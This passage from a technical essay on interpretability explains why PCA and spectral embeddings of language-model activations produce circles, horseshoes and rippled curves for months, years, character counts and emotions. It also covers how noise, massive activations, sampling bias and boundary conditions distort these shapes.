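The months form a cycle, so every month has the same number of neighbours on each side. Multiplying the matrix by cos(kx) gives, for the month at position x, the sum of C(d)·cos(k(x + d)) over all displacements d, where C(d) is the matrix entry for two months d apart. The terms for d and −d add up to 2C(d)·cos(kd)·cos(kx). The result is therefore a constant times the original cosine, so the cosine is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The sine of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so each frequency contributes two components of equal variance.

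The first such pair completes one cycle per year and places the months on a circle. The next component completes two cycles, so a three-dimensional plot shows a saddle-shaped loop. The argument does not require an exponential kernel, since the choice of kernel only determines how quickly the variances fall. For an exponential kernel with many evenly spaced points, the variances are proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), where k is π, 2π, 3π and so on.

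#### Open scales

A range of years has two ends, where this cancellation fails. For the exponential kernel, Karkada and colleagues show that each mode f instead satisfies −f″ = k²f, apart from a constant that keeps its average at zero. This is the same equation as for the modes of a box, but instead of levelling off at the ends, each mode has a slope there that depends on σ and on its own value. The modes alternate between sin(kx) and cos(kx) minus its average, and the allowed wavenumbers k are the solutions of

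- tan k = −σk for the sines,
- tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

The variances are again proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). With σ = 1, the first sine has k = 2.03 and the first cosine has k = 3.29. Their variances are 0.391 and 0.170, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

The horseshoe of Diaconis and colleagues is a special case of these formulas. Setting σ = 2 gives wavenumbers of 1.837 and 3.193 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 3.67 and 6.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same values as for the idealized legislators. As σ grows very large, the modes approach the cosines of a random walk. A list of years, a row of legislators and a random walk thus share one family of curves, so an analyst cannot tell from the horseshoe shape alone which of them produced it.

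#### Comparison with trained models

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the co-occurrence counts, so comparing the predicted curves with the embeddings tests the theory. They used 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and the years 1700 to 2020. The predicted circles, open loops and Lissajous curves closely resemble those in the embeddings. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, though usually not their absolute scale. The curves for years have kinks around the two world wars, where the frequency of war articles violates the assumption that all periods are alike.

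Google's language model Gemma 2 2B shows similar curves. They are weaker support for the theory, because Karkada and colleagues derived their results only for fixed word vectors, and a language model adapts each activation to its context. Part of the structure in Gemma also comes from how it splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For US states, Karkada and colleagues left out the first component, which has the most variance, because it separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest and did not describe geography.

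In this account, training approximately solves an eigenproblem, so the harmonics are already in the model's vectors before an analyst recovers them with PCA. The circle of months still appears when Karkada and colleagues delete every co-occurrence between months, because other seasonal words carry the same information.

Repeated eigendirections could still occur for a concept with two dimensions, because the components that change most slowly have the most variance. On a long, narrow map, harmonics along the length would therefore come before any component that varies along the width. Karkada and colleagues calculated the embedding of a square grid, where this cannot happen because both sides are equally long.

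### Telling a circle from a horseshoe

The formulas suggest how to check whether a concept forms a closed loop. The table gives the first four components for a loop and for three open lines with different values of σ, assuming many evenly spaced points.

| Shape | Wavenumbers | Variances relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, σ = 1 | 3.14, 3.14, 6.28, 6.28 | 1, 1, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Open line, σ = 0.1 | 2.86, 4.10, 5.76, 7.11 | 1, 0.93, 0.81, 0.72 |
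| Open line, σ = 1 | 2.03, 3.29, 4.91, 6.36 | 1, 0.43, 0.20, 0.12 |
| Open line, very large σ | 1.57, 3.14, 4.71, 6.28 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 |

With σ = 1, the variances alone distinguish the two shapes. With σ = 0.1, the association falls by a factor of e over about five years of a century, and the first two variances on an open line differ by only 7%. A little noise or uneven spacing could hide that difference.

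The frequencies are more reliable. On a loop, both leading components complete exactly one cycle over the range. On an open line with σ = 0.1, the first completes 0.91 of a cycle and the second 1.31. An analyst can see the difference by plotting each component against the year instead of against the other component.

A two-dimensional plot can be especially misleading about how far apart the ends are. With σ = 1, the gap between the tips of the horseshoe is 90% of its full width. With σ = 0.1, the gap is only 28%, and the plot looks like a circle with a small break. In the full space, however, the two ends are further apart than any other pair, because the exponential kernel falls steadily with distance. Comparing the complete activations for the first and last values therefore directly tests whether the scale forms a loop. December and January should be about as similar as any other neighbouring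 months, while 1900 and 1999 should be among the least similar years.

Changing the range also helps distinguish a loop with a fixed period from a horseshoe. Two years of dates would go around the loop twice, whereas a horseshoe would stretch to fit whatever range the analyst chose.

#### Months and years in Engels et al.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that a language model cannot represent along a single direction. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders and found groups for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They described all three as circular.

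The theory predicts a circle for months and weekdays because they are cyclic. The twentieth century does not wrap around, so its years should form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues' results for Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma support this reading. They report that the shape barely depends on the first and last years chosen, whereas a loop with a period of 100 years would repeat more than three times between 1700 and 2020. They did not study GPT-2 small, so its years could still behave differently. Comparing that model's complete activations for 1900 and 1999 would help show whether its years form a loop or an open curve.

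Engels and colleagues also tested whether each feature was irreducible. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into a mixture in which at least one part has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if a model's texts mentioned every combination of the two equally often. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

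A horseshoe passes this test for the same reason. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated, but both depend on the year, and no rotation can make them independent. The same holds for any smooth plane curve that is not straight. The test can therefore classify a bent line as an irreducible two-dimensional feature, although a single number is enough to locate a point along it.

Whether it is a mistake to call a bent line two-dimensional depends on what "two-dimensional" means. Engels and colleagues asked whether a single linear direction is enough, and for a bent line it is not. But a horseshoe represents only one independent quantity, as does a circle, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* accordingly describes hues, dates and twentieth-century years as intrinsically one-dimensional. Irreducibility therefore measures how the activations bend, and gives little information about their intrinsic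 dimension or whether the curve closes.

The regression test for harmonics from the preceding section can separate a circle from many horseshoes. On a circle, most values of the first coordinate correspond to two values of the second, so the first cannot predict the second. On an open line with σ = 1, the first coordinate turns back only in the outer 23% of the range, and the prediction works well for most points. With σ = 0.1, it turns back in the outer 45%, and the test becomes unreliable.

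### Curves that a model uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses such a curve, rather than only plotting it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150.

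A PCA of the 150 averages showed a twisting curve, and it took six components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. This high R² does not show that the model represents the count along a straight line, because a linear probe only needs one direction along which the count increases steadily.

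The curve also differs from Karkada and colleagues' theory. With an exponential kernel on an open line, the first six components explain at most about 91% of the variance, however large σ is. Similarity between character counts must therefore fall more gently over short distances than an exponential. The sparse directions that respond to the count cover wider ranges at higher counts, so similarity depends on the size of the counts as well as the distance between them.

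#### Ripples from limited dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity between two counts falls as the counts get further apart, becomes negative, and then becomes positive again. They call this ringing. To explain it, they started with an ideal similarity matrix for 150 points on a circle, in which nearby points are similar and distant ones are unrelated. When they kept only the five leading eigenvectors, the similarities showed the same ringing and the circle became rippled.

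A simplified version shows why. The five leading eigenvectors are the constant and two sine–cosine pairs. If all five have equal weight, the similarity between points separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5.

This falls from 1 at θ = 0 to zero at 72° and about −0.25 at 105°, then rises through zero at 144° to 0.2 at 180°. These ripples occur because two frequencies are too few to form a narrow peak without them.

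The calculation alone does not show whether the model or the analyst caused the ringing, because an analyst who kept five components would produce it too. But Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing in the cosine similarities between the average activations, which are computed without solving an eigenproblem. They argue that the model packs many distinguishable counts into few dimensions. In a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each point attracted its nearest neighbours on the curve and repelled all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, again without an eigenproblem. Both toy models avoid endpoints by using a circle, so they explain the ripples but not the exact shape of an open scale.

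#### Interventions

To test whether the curve affects the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components of the count from the activations of one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then replaced the count instead of removing it. In a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

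Attention heads, which transfer information between tokens in a transformer, provide further evidence. Some heads compare the current count with the width of the previous line. Beforehand, the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.25. Such a head's weights rotate them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, and the head therefore responds when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

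This mechanism needs a curve because if counts and widths lay on straight lines, a head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing without marking where they are close. The first component already puts the character counts in order, so the extra components are redundant as coordinates for the count, but they let the model compare two counts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that each of the important heads in the first layer writes its output almost along a single line, and that the sum of these outputs forms the curve.

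These experiments are the best evidence that the harmonics are part of the model's computation. They do not show that every harmonic matters, because the replacement experiment changed all six components together. A more specific test would keep the first two components and replace only the others.

### A parabola of emotions

Emotions are a harder case, because psychologists usually describe them with two quantities. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. In human ratings, strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions tend to have high arousal, so a plot of arousal against valence forms a V with neutral emotions at the bottom. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports a similar V in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. A harmonic of valence would produce much the same shape, since it is also high at both ends of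 the valence range and low in the middle.

Choi and Weber used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the model's activations for the two apart and took its accuracy as the distance between them. Multidimensional scaling of these distances produced the V. They compared the V with human ratings of valence and arousal by rotating and rescaling one set of points to fit the other. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

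Choi and Weber then used Isomap to straighten the V. They scored the result from 0 to 1 on trustworthiness, which measures whether neighbours in the embedding were also neighbours in the original data. With one coordinate, Isomap improved the median score by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With more coordinates, it made almost no difference. They suggest that the one-coordinate improvement comes from unrolling the V into a line.

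This explanation is incomplete, because the first coordinate of a simple parabola already puts the points in the right order, so straightening the curve should hardly improve the score. For a large improvement, the parabola's arms would have to overlap along that coordinate, or the emotions would have to lie well away from the curve. Choi and Weber also chose the number of neighbours that gave Isomap its best score, an advantage that multidimensional scaling did not have.

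Using accuracy as the distance could have produced the V. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, and its average in Gemma was above 0.9 in every layer, so moderately different and very different emotions end up almost equally far apart. Diaconis and colleagues flattened large distances in a similar way and obtained a horseshoe from legislators placed on a straight line.

The spread of the eigenvalues also suggests flattened distances. Choi and Weber report that Gemma's participation ratio, which measures how many components share the variance, is about 17. The ratio would be 19 if all 20 emotions were equally far apart. The first two coordinates therefore show a small departure from nearly uniform distances, which is poor evidence for a surface with exactly two dimensions.

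There are also reasons to think the V is real. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with cosine distances between average activations, which do not depend on a classifier's accuracy. Emotions again formed meaningful clusters, and the match with human ratings was significant across all layers. The main findings also held in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Choi and Weber found a similar V in brain recordings from 123 people, but this adds less support because those distances also came from classifiers.

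However, the match with human ratings cannot show that the models represent arousal separately. The human ratings form a V, so a model that represented only valence could match them well if its second component were a harmonic of valence. Isomap cannot settle the question either. When Choi and Weber applied it to the human ratings, it again returned a smooth line from unpleasant to pleasant, even though people had rated valence and arousal separately.

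Alternatively, the models may use one direction for pleasant intensity and another for unpleasant intensity. Two straight arms that meet at neutral would also look like a V. By Engels and colleagues' definition, this arrangement would be a reducible mixture, unlike a smooth parabola.

A better test would compare emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as sadness and anger. If the second coordinate is only a harmonic of valence, it should have nearly the same value for both. If it still predicts human ratings of arousal after the analyst removes everything that valence can predict, the models represent at least part of arousal as a separate quantity.

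## Noise, and why other concepts are not ordinary noise

The curves in the preceding section came mostly from one vector per word or from averages over many texts. A single activation is much messier because it depends on everything else in the text. Statisticians have worked out in some detail how random noise affects a neighbourhood graph, and analysts can use their results to estimate how much averaging they need. These results apply only partly to language models, because most of what looks like noise in an activation is other information that the model represents.

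### Distances in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose 63 points lie around a circle of radius 1, with neighbours about 0.1 apart, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the number of entries in a Llama 2-7b activation. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every coordinate of each point.

The noise is small in any one coordinate but adds up over all of them. It moves each point by about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, more than six times the radius of the circle. The difference between the noise in two points has a variance of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per coordinate, so noise adds about 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82 to their squared distance, with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 1.8. Without noise, the squared distance between neighbours would be 0.01.

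The spread of 1.8 does the damage, while the 82 does little harm by itself because it is the same for every pair. A point's nearest neighbour is closer than the next point along by only 0.03 in squared distance, so after adding noise it appears closer just 50.5% of the time. A point on the opposite side of the circle still appears further away than the neighbour about 96% of the time. The noisy distances therefore keep some coarse information but almost none of the local information that a neighbourhood graph needs.

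Averaging helps quickly. If each point is the average of N activations with independent noise, both the offset and its spread fall by a factor of N:

| | One prompt per point | 1,000 prompts per point |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per coordinate | 0.1 | 0.0032 |
| Average addition to a squared distance | 82 | 0.082 |
| Spread of that addition | 1.8 | 0.0018 |
| True squared distance between neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 |

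With 1,000 prompts, the offset is still eight times the true value, but the graph is almost always correct. With 100 prompts, the spread would be 0.018 and many connections would still be wrong.

*Connection graph Laplacian methods can be made robust to noise* (El Karoui and Wu, 2014) proves a general version of this calculation. For Gaussian noise, every noisy squared distance is close to the true one plus the total noise variances of the two points. In one of the paper's examples, this holds as long as the noise per coordinate shrinks faster than p^(−1/4), where p is the number of dimensions. The noise vector can then be much longer than the signal. For 4,096 dimensions, p^(−1/4) is 0.125. The theorem describes the limit as p grows, not a fixed p, but it is consistent with the earlier example, where noise of 0.1 leaves the distances barely usable.

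### Three limits on recovery

Ting and Jordan prove that noise can remove all information about a manifold's directions from a small neighbourhood. In their lemma, both the noise and the neighbourhoods shrink, but the neighbourhoods shrink faster. The points in a neighbourhood then become evenly distributed over a ball in the full space, so no direction stands out. Methods that start from local planes, such as LTSA, therefore fail under these conditions.

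More data can make this problem worse. With a fixed number of neighbours, each neighbourhood gets smaller as the sample grows and eventually becomes smaller than the noise. Ting and Jordan's noisy S-curve was already near that point. Its 3,000 points filled a slab about 0.2 thick, so a ball around a point needed a radius of about 0.09, almost half that thickness, to contain 15 neighbours.

Neighbourhoods much larger than the noise can still work. *The Noisy Laplacian*, by Kokot, Murad and Meila, treats a noisy manifold as a thickened one, so that a noisy circle becomes a flat ring. The thickness acts like the shortest side of the box with sides 9π, 3π and π. Modes that vary along the manifold come first, and modes that vary across the thickness appear only above an eigenvalue threshold proportional to 1/r², where r is the amplitude of the noise. Below this threshold, the modes match those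 of the clean manifold with an error proportional to r.

For a ring of inner radius 0.5 and outer radius 1.5, the formula for a box gives a good approximation. The circle's modes have eigenvalues 1, 4, 9 and so on, each occurring twice. The first noise mode, which varies across the ring, has eigenvalue π² ≈ 9.9, so six useful modes come before it. Halving the ring's thickness raises that eigenvalue to about 39 and the number of useful modes to twelve.

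In experiments on a sphere, the correlation between noisy and clean modes dropped sharply at the threshold. Simulated configurations of toluene with added noise showed the same pattern, as did LTSA and variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data into a few coordinates. When an autoencoder had one more coordinate than the sphere needed, the extra one encoded noise.

These results do not contradict the failures on the S-curve, because the leading coordinates can be stable under noise and still miss a direction. For a 3 by 1 rectangle with a thickness of 0.2, the first mode along the width has eigenvalue 9.9 and the first noise mode has eigenvalue 247, so noise did not displace the width. Harmonics of the length displaced it, as they do on clean data.

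Kokot and colleagues assume that noise is perpendicular to the manifold, does not depend on the position along it, and stays within the manifold's reach, the distance at which the nearest point on the manifold stops being unique. The reach of the unit circle is 1, so their theorem does not cover noise that moves points by 6.4. The theorem also concerns the case of infinitely many points. When there is noise, *Spectral Convergence Rate of Graph Laplacian* (2015) gives a sample-size condition that depends on the dimension of the whole space, which would be impractical with thousands of dimensions. Kokot and colleagues reply that if an error of about r is acceptable, the required sample depends mainly on the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

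Ding and Wu (2020), in *Impact of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Bandwidth on Graph Laplacian Spectrum*, study noise spread over very many dimensions. They set the noise variance to 1 per coordinate, let the number of points n grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, and let the variance of the signal grow as n^α. The behaviour changes at α = 1, where the signal's variance becomes comparable to the total variance of the noise:

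- Below α = 1, the matrix of similarities is not close to the clean one. Most of its eigenvalues follow the distribution that pure noise produces. A few stand out, but some of these come from the exponential weighting itself, so they are hard to interpret.
- From α = 1 to α = 2, the noisy matrix is close to the clean one after rescaling and adding a multiple of the identity matrix.
- Above α = 2, the usual scale for the weights is too small compared with the signal, and a larger one is necessary.

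Averaging moves the circle across this threshold. The circle's variance is 0.5 in each of its two directions, which is 50 times the noise variance per coordinate. With 4,096 points instead of 63, this ratio gives α = 0.47. Averaging over 1,000 prompts raises the ratio to 50,000 and α to 1.3.

PCA tolerates much more noise. When there are as many points as dimensions, it can start to detect a direction once the signal's variance along it exceeds the noise variance of a single coordinate. So PCA could find the plane of the circle without averaging, and projecting the points onto that plane would remove almost all the noise. This may be one reason PCA gives clear pictures of activations. With enough noise, however, it will miss the smaller components of a curve that bends through many dimensions.

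### Corrections for random noise

Some effects of noise are simple to correct. If noise adds the same constant c to every squared distance, it multiplies every weight exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/h²) by exp(−c/h²). Many versions of the graph Laplacian divide each row of weights by its sum, which cancels this factor.

The diagonal is an exception, because a point's distance to itself stays zero. With h = 1 and c = 82, each point has a weight of 1 with itself and about 10^(−36) with any other point, so the matrix is nearly the identity. El Karoui and Wu recommend setting the diagonal to zero. They also recommend connecting every pair of points rather than only nearest neighbours, because noise changes which points are nearest.

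Unequal noise needs a further correction. It adds c_i + c_j to the squared distance between points i and j, which multiplies their weight by one factor for each point. Dividing by row sums cancels only one of these factors. *Doubly-Stochastic Normalization of the Gaussian Kernel is Robust to Heteroskedastic Noise* (2020) sets the diagonal to zero and scales rows and columns together until each sums to 1, which cancels both factors. The paper shows that the usual normalizations are biased under unequal noise, and that the doubly stochastic one recovers structure in single-cell gene activity data.

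Averages of activations can easily have unequal noise because they may be taken over different numbers of prompts. In the circle example, the noise in an average of 1,000 prompts adds 0.04 to each of its squared distances, but the noise in an average of 10 prompts adds 4.1, which is more than the largest true squared distance on the circle. A year with only a few texts would appear far from all the others, even if the model represented it normally.

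No normalization removes the spread, so the scale h also matters. *Learning Low-Dimensional Nonlinear Structures from High-Dimensional Noisy Data* (Ding and Ma, 2022) sets h² to a chosen percentile of the squared distances between all pairs and proves that the resulting embedding converges to the noiseless one if the signal is strong enough. The method uses the weight matrix directly, so its target differs from a graph Laplacian's.

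For the circle without averaging, this rule would set h² to about 82. The spread of 1.8 then changes a weight by only about 2%, but moving from a neighbour to the opposite side of the circle also changes it by only 5%. Over such a narrow range, the exponential is almost a straight line, so the method behaves much like PCA. A wide scale therefore suppresses noise but also loses the local detail that an analyst would use a spectral embedding to capture.

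### A few very large coordinates

Noise in activations is spread very unevenly over the coordinates. In some models, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes these massive activations as large in absolute terms and rare among the surrounding values.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Models without such values needed hundreds of components. A dominant first component can therefore reflect a single coordinate rather than a low-dimensional concept.

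The effect on distances depends on how much such a coordinate varies. If it averages 8,000 and varies by 1% between texts, it adds 12,800 to a typical squared distance. If it is constant, it has no effect on distances or on PCA after centring, but it dominates cosine similarity. Adding a constant 8,000 to every point in the circle example would bring every cosine similarity to within one millionth of 1.

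Analysts cannot expect better training to remove these coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the weights of one layer. The connections that carry activations forward then preserve them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer. These models still formed the same kind of outlier in that channel, at the first token of the text, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

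An analyst can leave the outliers out of the distance calculation because they stay in fixed coordinates and at predictable tokens. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance also limits their influence, but it can change which concept comes first, as rescaling the swiss roll's width did.

### Other concepts

The rest of the "noise" in an activation is largely other concepts. Under superposition, a song's genre, artist and language are noise to someone studying its year. These concepts differ from the noise in the theorems in several ways.

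Other concepts differ from ordinary noise partly because they occupy fewer directions. In the circle example, the total noise variance of 41 is spread over 4,096 directions. If ten directions held all of it, the noise would still add 82 to a squared distance on average, but the spread of that addition would rise from 1.8 to 37. Averaging 1,000 prompts would reduce the spread to 0.037, which is still larger than the squared distance of 0.01 between neighbours. Without averaging, PCA would also rank the ten directions ahead of the circle, since each would have eight times the circle's variance. El Karoui and Wu's theorem excludes this case by requiring the noise variance in every direction to shrink towards zero.

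Levin and Lyzinski (2016), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps from Sparse, Noisy Similarity Measurements*, prove that Laplacian eigenmaps can tolerate errors in the similarities, and even many missing similarities, if the errors are independent and average to zero. But other concepts, such as genre, affect many distances at once. Two jazz songs from different decades are more similar than their years suggest, and so is every other such pair, so these errors all have the same sign and don't cancel.

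A concept with a large effect can also have its own modes. If a sample contains English and Japanese titles whose activations form two separate clusters, the slowest mode of the graph will distinguish the languages, regardless of how the years are arranged. The year may still appear in a later mode, as the width of a long strip does.

### When averaging leaves a bias

We can write the activation for a work from year t as m(t) + u, where m(t) is the representation of the year and u is everything else. The average over many works from year t approaches m(t) plus the mean of u for that year. If the mean of u is the same in every year, averaging recovers the curve m(t) up to a constant shift. If the mean of u changes with t, that change becomes part of the curve, and adding more works from the same source does not reduce it.

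Suppose films make up 20% of a sample's works from 1950 and 60% of its works from 2020, and the average activations of films and other works differ by a vector of length 5. The average for 2020 is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 units further in the film direction than the average for 1950. This distance equals the diameter of the circle in the earlier example. If the share of films rises steadily, the averages move along a smooth line in chronological order, even if the model does not represent years. If the share of songs rises until 1980 and then falls, the averages also bend, and PCA could show something like a horseshoe.

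Such a bias is more dangerous than random noise because it can create a false curve as well as hide a real one. Sampling more works per year would only make the false curve smoother.

An analyst can remove the bias caused by known categories by averaging films, songs and books separately for each year and then giving the three averages equal weight. To measure the bias, the analyst can replace each work with a random work of the same type from any year. Any curve that remains comes from the mix of types alone. Neither method accounts for unrecorded differences, such as changes in genre or in the style of titles.

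The character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied are a more favourable case, because the number of characters already on a line depends little on the topic. The count still depends partly on the line width, which the model also represents, since a count of 140 can occur only in text wrapped at 140 characters or more.

Karkada and colleagues avoided averaging in their work on Gemma 2 2B. They used one template for each category, such as "In the year" followed by the year, and recorded the activation at the last token. A fixed template keeps the surrounding text constant but cannot remove information from the word itself, such as the digits that two years share.

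The month of May is another example. Word embeddings give "may" a single vector that also reflects its use as a verb, which pulls it away from the circle of months. More text from the same source would not help, because the verb would keep appearing. Karkada and colleagues therefore left May out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, the prompt makes clear that the word means a month, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

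### Deleting every link between the months

Correlations with other concepts can also help preserve a shape. Karkada and colleagues tested this on word embeddings from Wikipedia with a 25,000-word vocabulary. They replaced the observed co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which set all 144 month-to-month entries of the matrix M to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

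The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The inner products between their vectors also closely matched the original associations, although the matrix no longer contained those associations. The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so it helps to place both months.

In a second test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any links between months. The seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, so the method alone does not produce the circle.

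The explanation uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a change to a matrix can rotate its eigenvectors. The limit is roughly the size of the change, measured by its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, divided by the gap between the eigenvalues of interest and the others. If many words depend on the time of year, the eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of such words, and so do the gaps around them. Deleting the links between the twelve months is a change of fixed size, so its effect shrinks as the number of seasonal words grows.

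In a simple model, N words are evenly spaced around the year, and the association between two of them is a·cos θ, where θ is the angle between their positions. The sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year then have eigenvalue aN/2, and all other eigenvalues are zero. Deleting the month-to-month entries is a change of size 6a. With 1,000 words, the gap between eigenvalues is 500a, so the change is 1.2% of the gap.

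With only 22 words, the ratio is 55% and the theorem guarantees very little, but this model can be solved exactly. If the months and the ten other words are each evenly spaced, the deletion shrinks the months' circle to 59% of the radius of the other words' circle without distorting it. With 988 other words, the months' circle has 99% of the other circle's radius. The months' circle keeps its shape even when the change is large because deleting all the links affects every month equally.

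The number of dimensions also matters. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the zeros that replaced the deleted entries. Keeping only the leading 1,000 dimensions forces the vectors to rely on patterns that many words share. Similarly, the low modes of a noisy manifold are reliable because dropping the higher modes discards most of what is specific to individual points.

This protection has limits. The deletion changed just 144 of the 625 million entries, but a growing share of films would affect the average for every year. A concept that few other words reflect would also have a small eigenvalue gap and could lose its shape after a minor change. Karkada and colleagues ran the experiment on word embeddings, so it does not show how a language model would represent the months if its training text never mentioned two of them together.

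## Distortion at the ends of a range

Boundary bias does not depend on noise, and more data does not remove it. Laplacian eigenmaps placed the points of the four-point path closer together at the ends than in the middle, and this compression is even stronger on a path with more points.

### Why the coordinate levels off

A point at the end of a path has only one neighbour, so for a mode f the first row of the eigenproblem is f₁ − f₂ = λf₁. Adding the second row gives f₂ − f₃ = λ(f₁ + f₂), and continuing this way shows that each gap equals λ times the sum of all the values before it. For the first mode, this sum grows from a single term at the end of the path towards the middle, and the gaps grow with it. With four points, the first gap is 0.586 × 0.653 = 0.38 and the second is 0.586 × (0.653 + 0.271) = 0.54. With 100 points, the first gap is about 3% of the middle one.

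In the limit of infinitely many points, a coordinate's slope at the end of the range is zero. Mathematicians call this the Neumann condition. On a surface, only the slope perpendicular to the edge must be zero, so the coordinate can still vary along the edge.

On an interval from 0 to 1, the first mode is cos(πx), which falls from 1 to −1. The first 10% of the interval takes up (1 − cos 0.1π)/2, or 2.4%, of that range, while the middle 10% takes up 15.6%.

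The algorithm imposes a condition at the edge even though it contains no information about where the edge is. Belkin, Que and colleagues (2012), in *Toward understanding complex spaces*, explain this by applying a graph Laplacian to a fixed smooth function. In the interior, the slopes on opposite sides of a point cancel, leaving a second derivative of moderate size. At the edge, nothing cancels the slope, so the result is roughly proportional to the slope divided by the width of the neighbourhood.

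If the neighbourhoods become ten times narrower, the edge region contains a tenth as many points, but the Laplacian's output there is ten times larger and its square a hundred times larger. The edge region's contribution to the sum of squares therefore grows without limit as the neighbourhoods shrink, unless the slope is zero. An eigenvector cannot behave like this, because the Laplacian only rescales it. Belkin and colleagues note that the symmetric normalized Laplacian is the one exception among the common variants. Its zero-slope condition applies to the mode divided by the square root of the sampling density, so uneven sampling near an edge can tilt the modes there.

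A chart that preserves distances must change by one unit per unit of length everywhere, including at the edge. Ting and Jordan (2018), in *On Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction, Linear Smoothing and Autoencoding*, conclude that a method with the Neumann condition cannot recover such a chart. This is compatible with the swiss-roll experiment, where a linear fit to many diffusion-map modes reconstructed the sheet accurately. A sum of many modes can follow a straight line and level off only very near each end, but no finite sum has the correct slope at the edge itself.

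### Correcting or replacing the edge condition

Ting and Jordan propose a correction called vector field inversion. It starts from a coordinate φ that has the right order but the wrong spacing:

1. Estimate a matrix V that measures how any function changes in the direction in which φ increases, as in manifold deflation.
2. Rescale the rows of V so that they measure change per unit of distance in the original data. Without this step, V would measure change relative to φ, and φ itself would already have a slope of 1 everywhere.
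3. Find a smooth function φ̃ for which Vφ̃ is as close as possible to 1 at every point.

The last step uses kernel ridge regression, which gives φ̃ = K(KVᵀVK + αI)⁻¹KVᵀ**1**. Here K is a matrix of similarities between points, **1** is a vector of ones, and α controls how strongly the method penalizes rough solutions. The penalty is necessary because inverting V directly gave meaningless results.

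On a noisy S-curve, manifold deflation compressed the sheet near its ends. After vector field inversion, strips of equal width on the original sheet also had equal widths in the embedding. The evidence is again a plot without an error score. The correction also relies on the slope of φ near the edge, where it is hardest to estimate because φ barely changes.

Other spectral methods avoid the flattening from the start. On an evenly spaced path, weights of 2 and −1 on the second and third points predict a linear function's end value exactly, because f₁ = 2f₂ − f₃. LTSA and Hessian eigenmaps also assign zero error to linear functions. Ting and Jordan show that both methods impose a condition on second derivatives at the edge, which linear functions satisfy because their second derivatives are zero. In their swiss-roll comparison, LTSA came closest to the flat sheet, while the graph Laplacian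 distorted it near the edges.

The same paper constructs a Laplacian without any edge condition, but its eigenvectors are useless as coordinates. On a line segment, cos(√λ·x) solves the limiting equation for every positive λ, so the equation does not determine a first or second mode.

The choice of condition can even decide whether an interval looks open or closed. *Convergence, optimization and stability of singular eigenmaps* (2024) gives the first two modes of the interval from −1 to 1 under three conditions:

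- The Neumann condition gives sin(πx/2) and cos(πx), which trace the familiar parabola.
- The Dirichlet condition, which requires every mode to be zero at the ends, gives cos(πx/2) and sin(πx). Both are zero at both ends, so the curve closes into a loop.
- A periodic condition, which treats the two ends as the same point, gives sin(πx) and cos(πx), which trace a circle.

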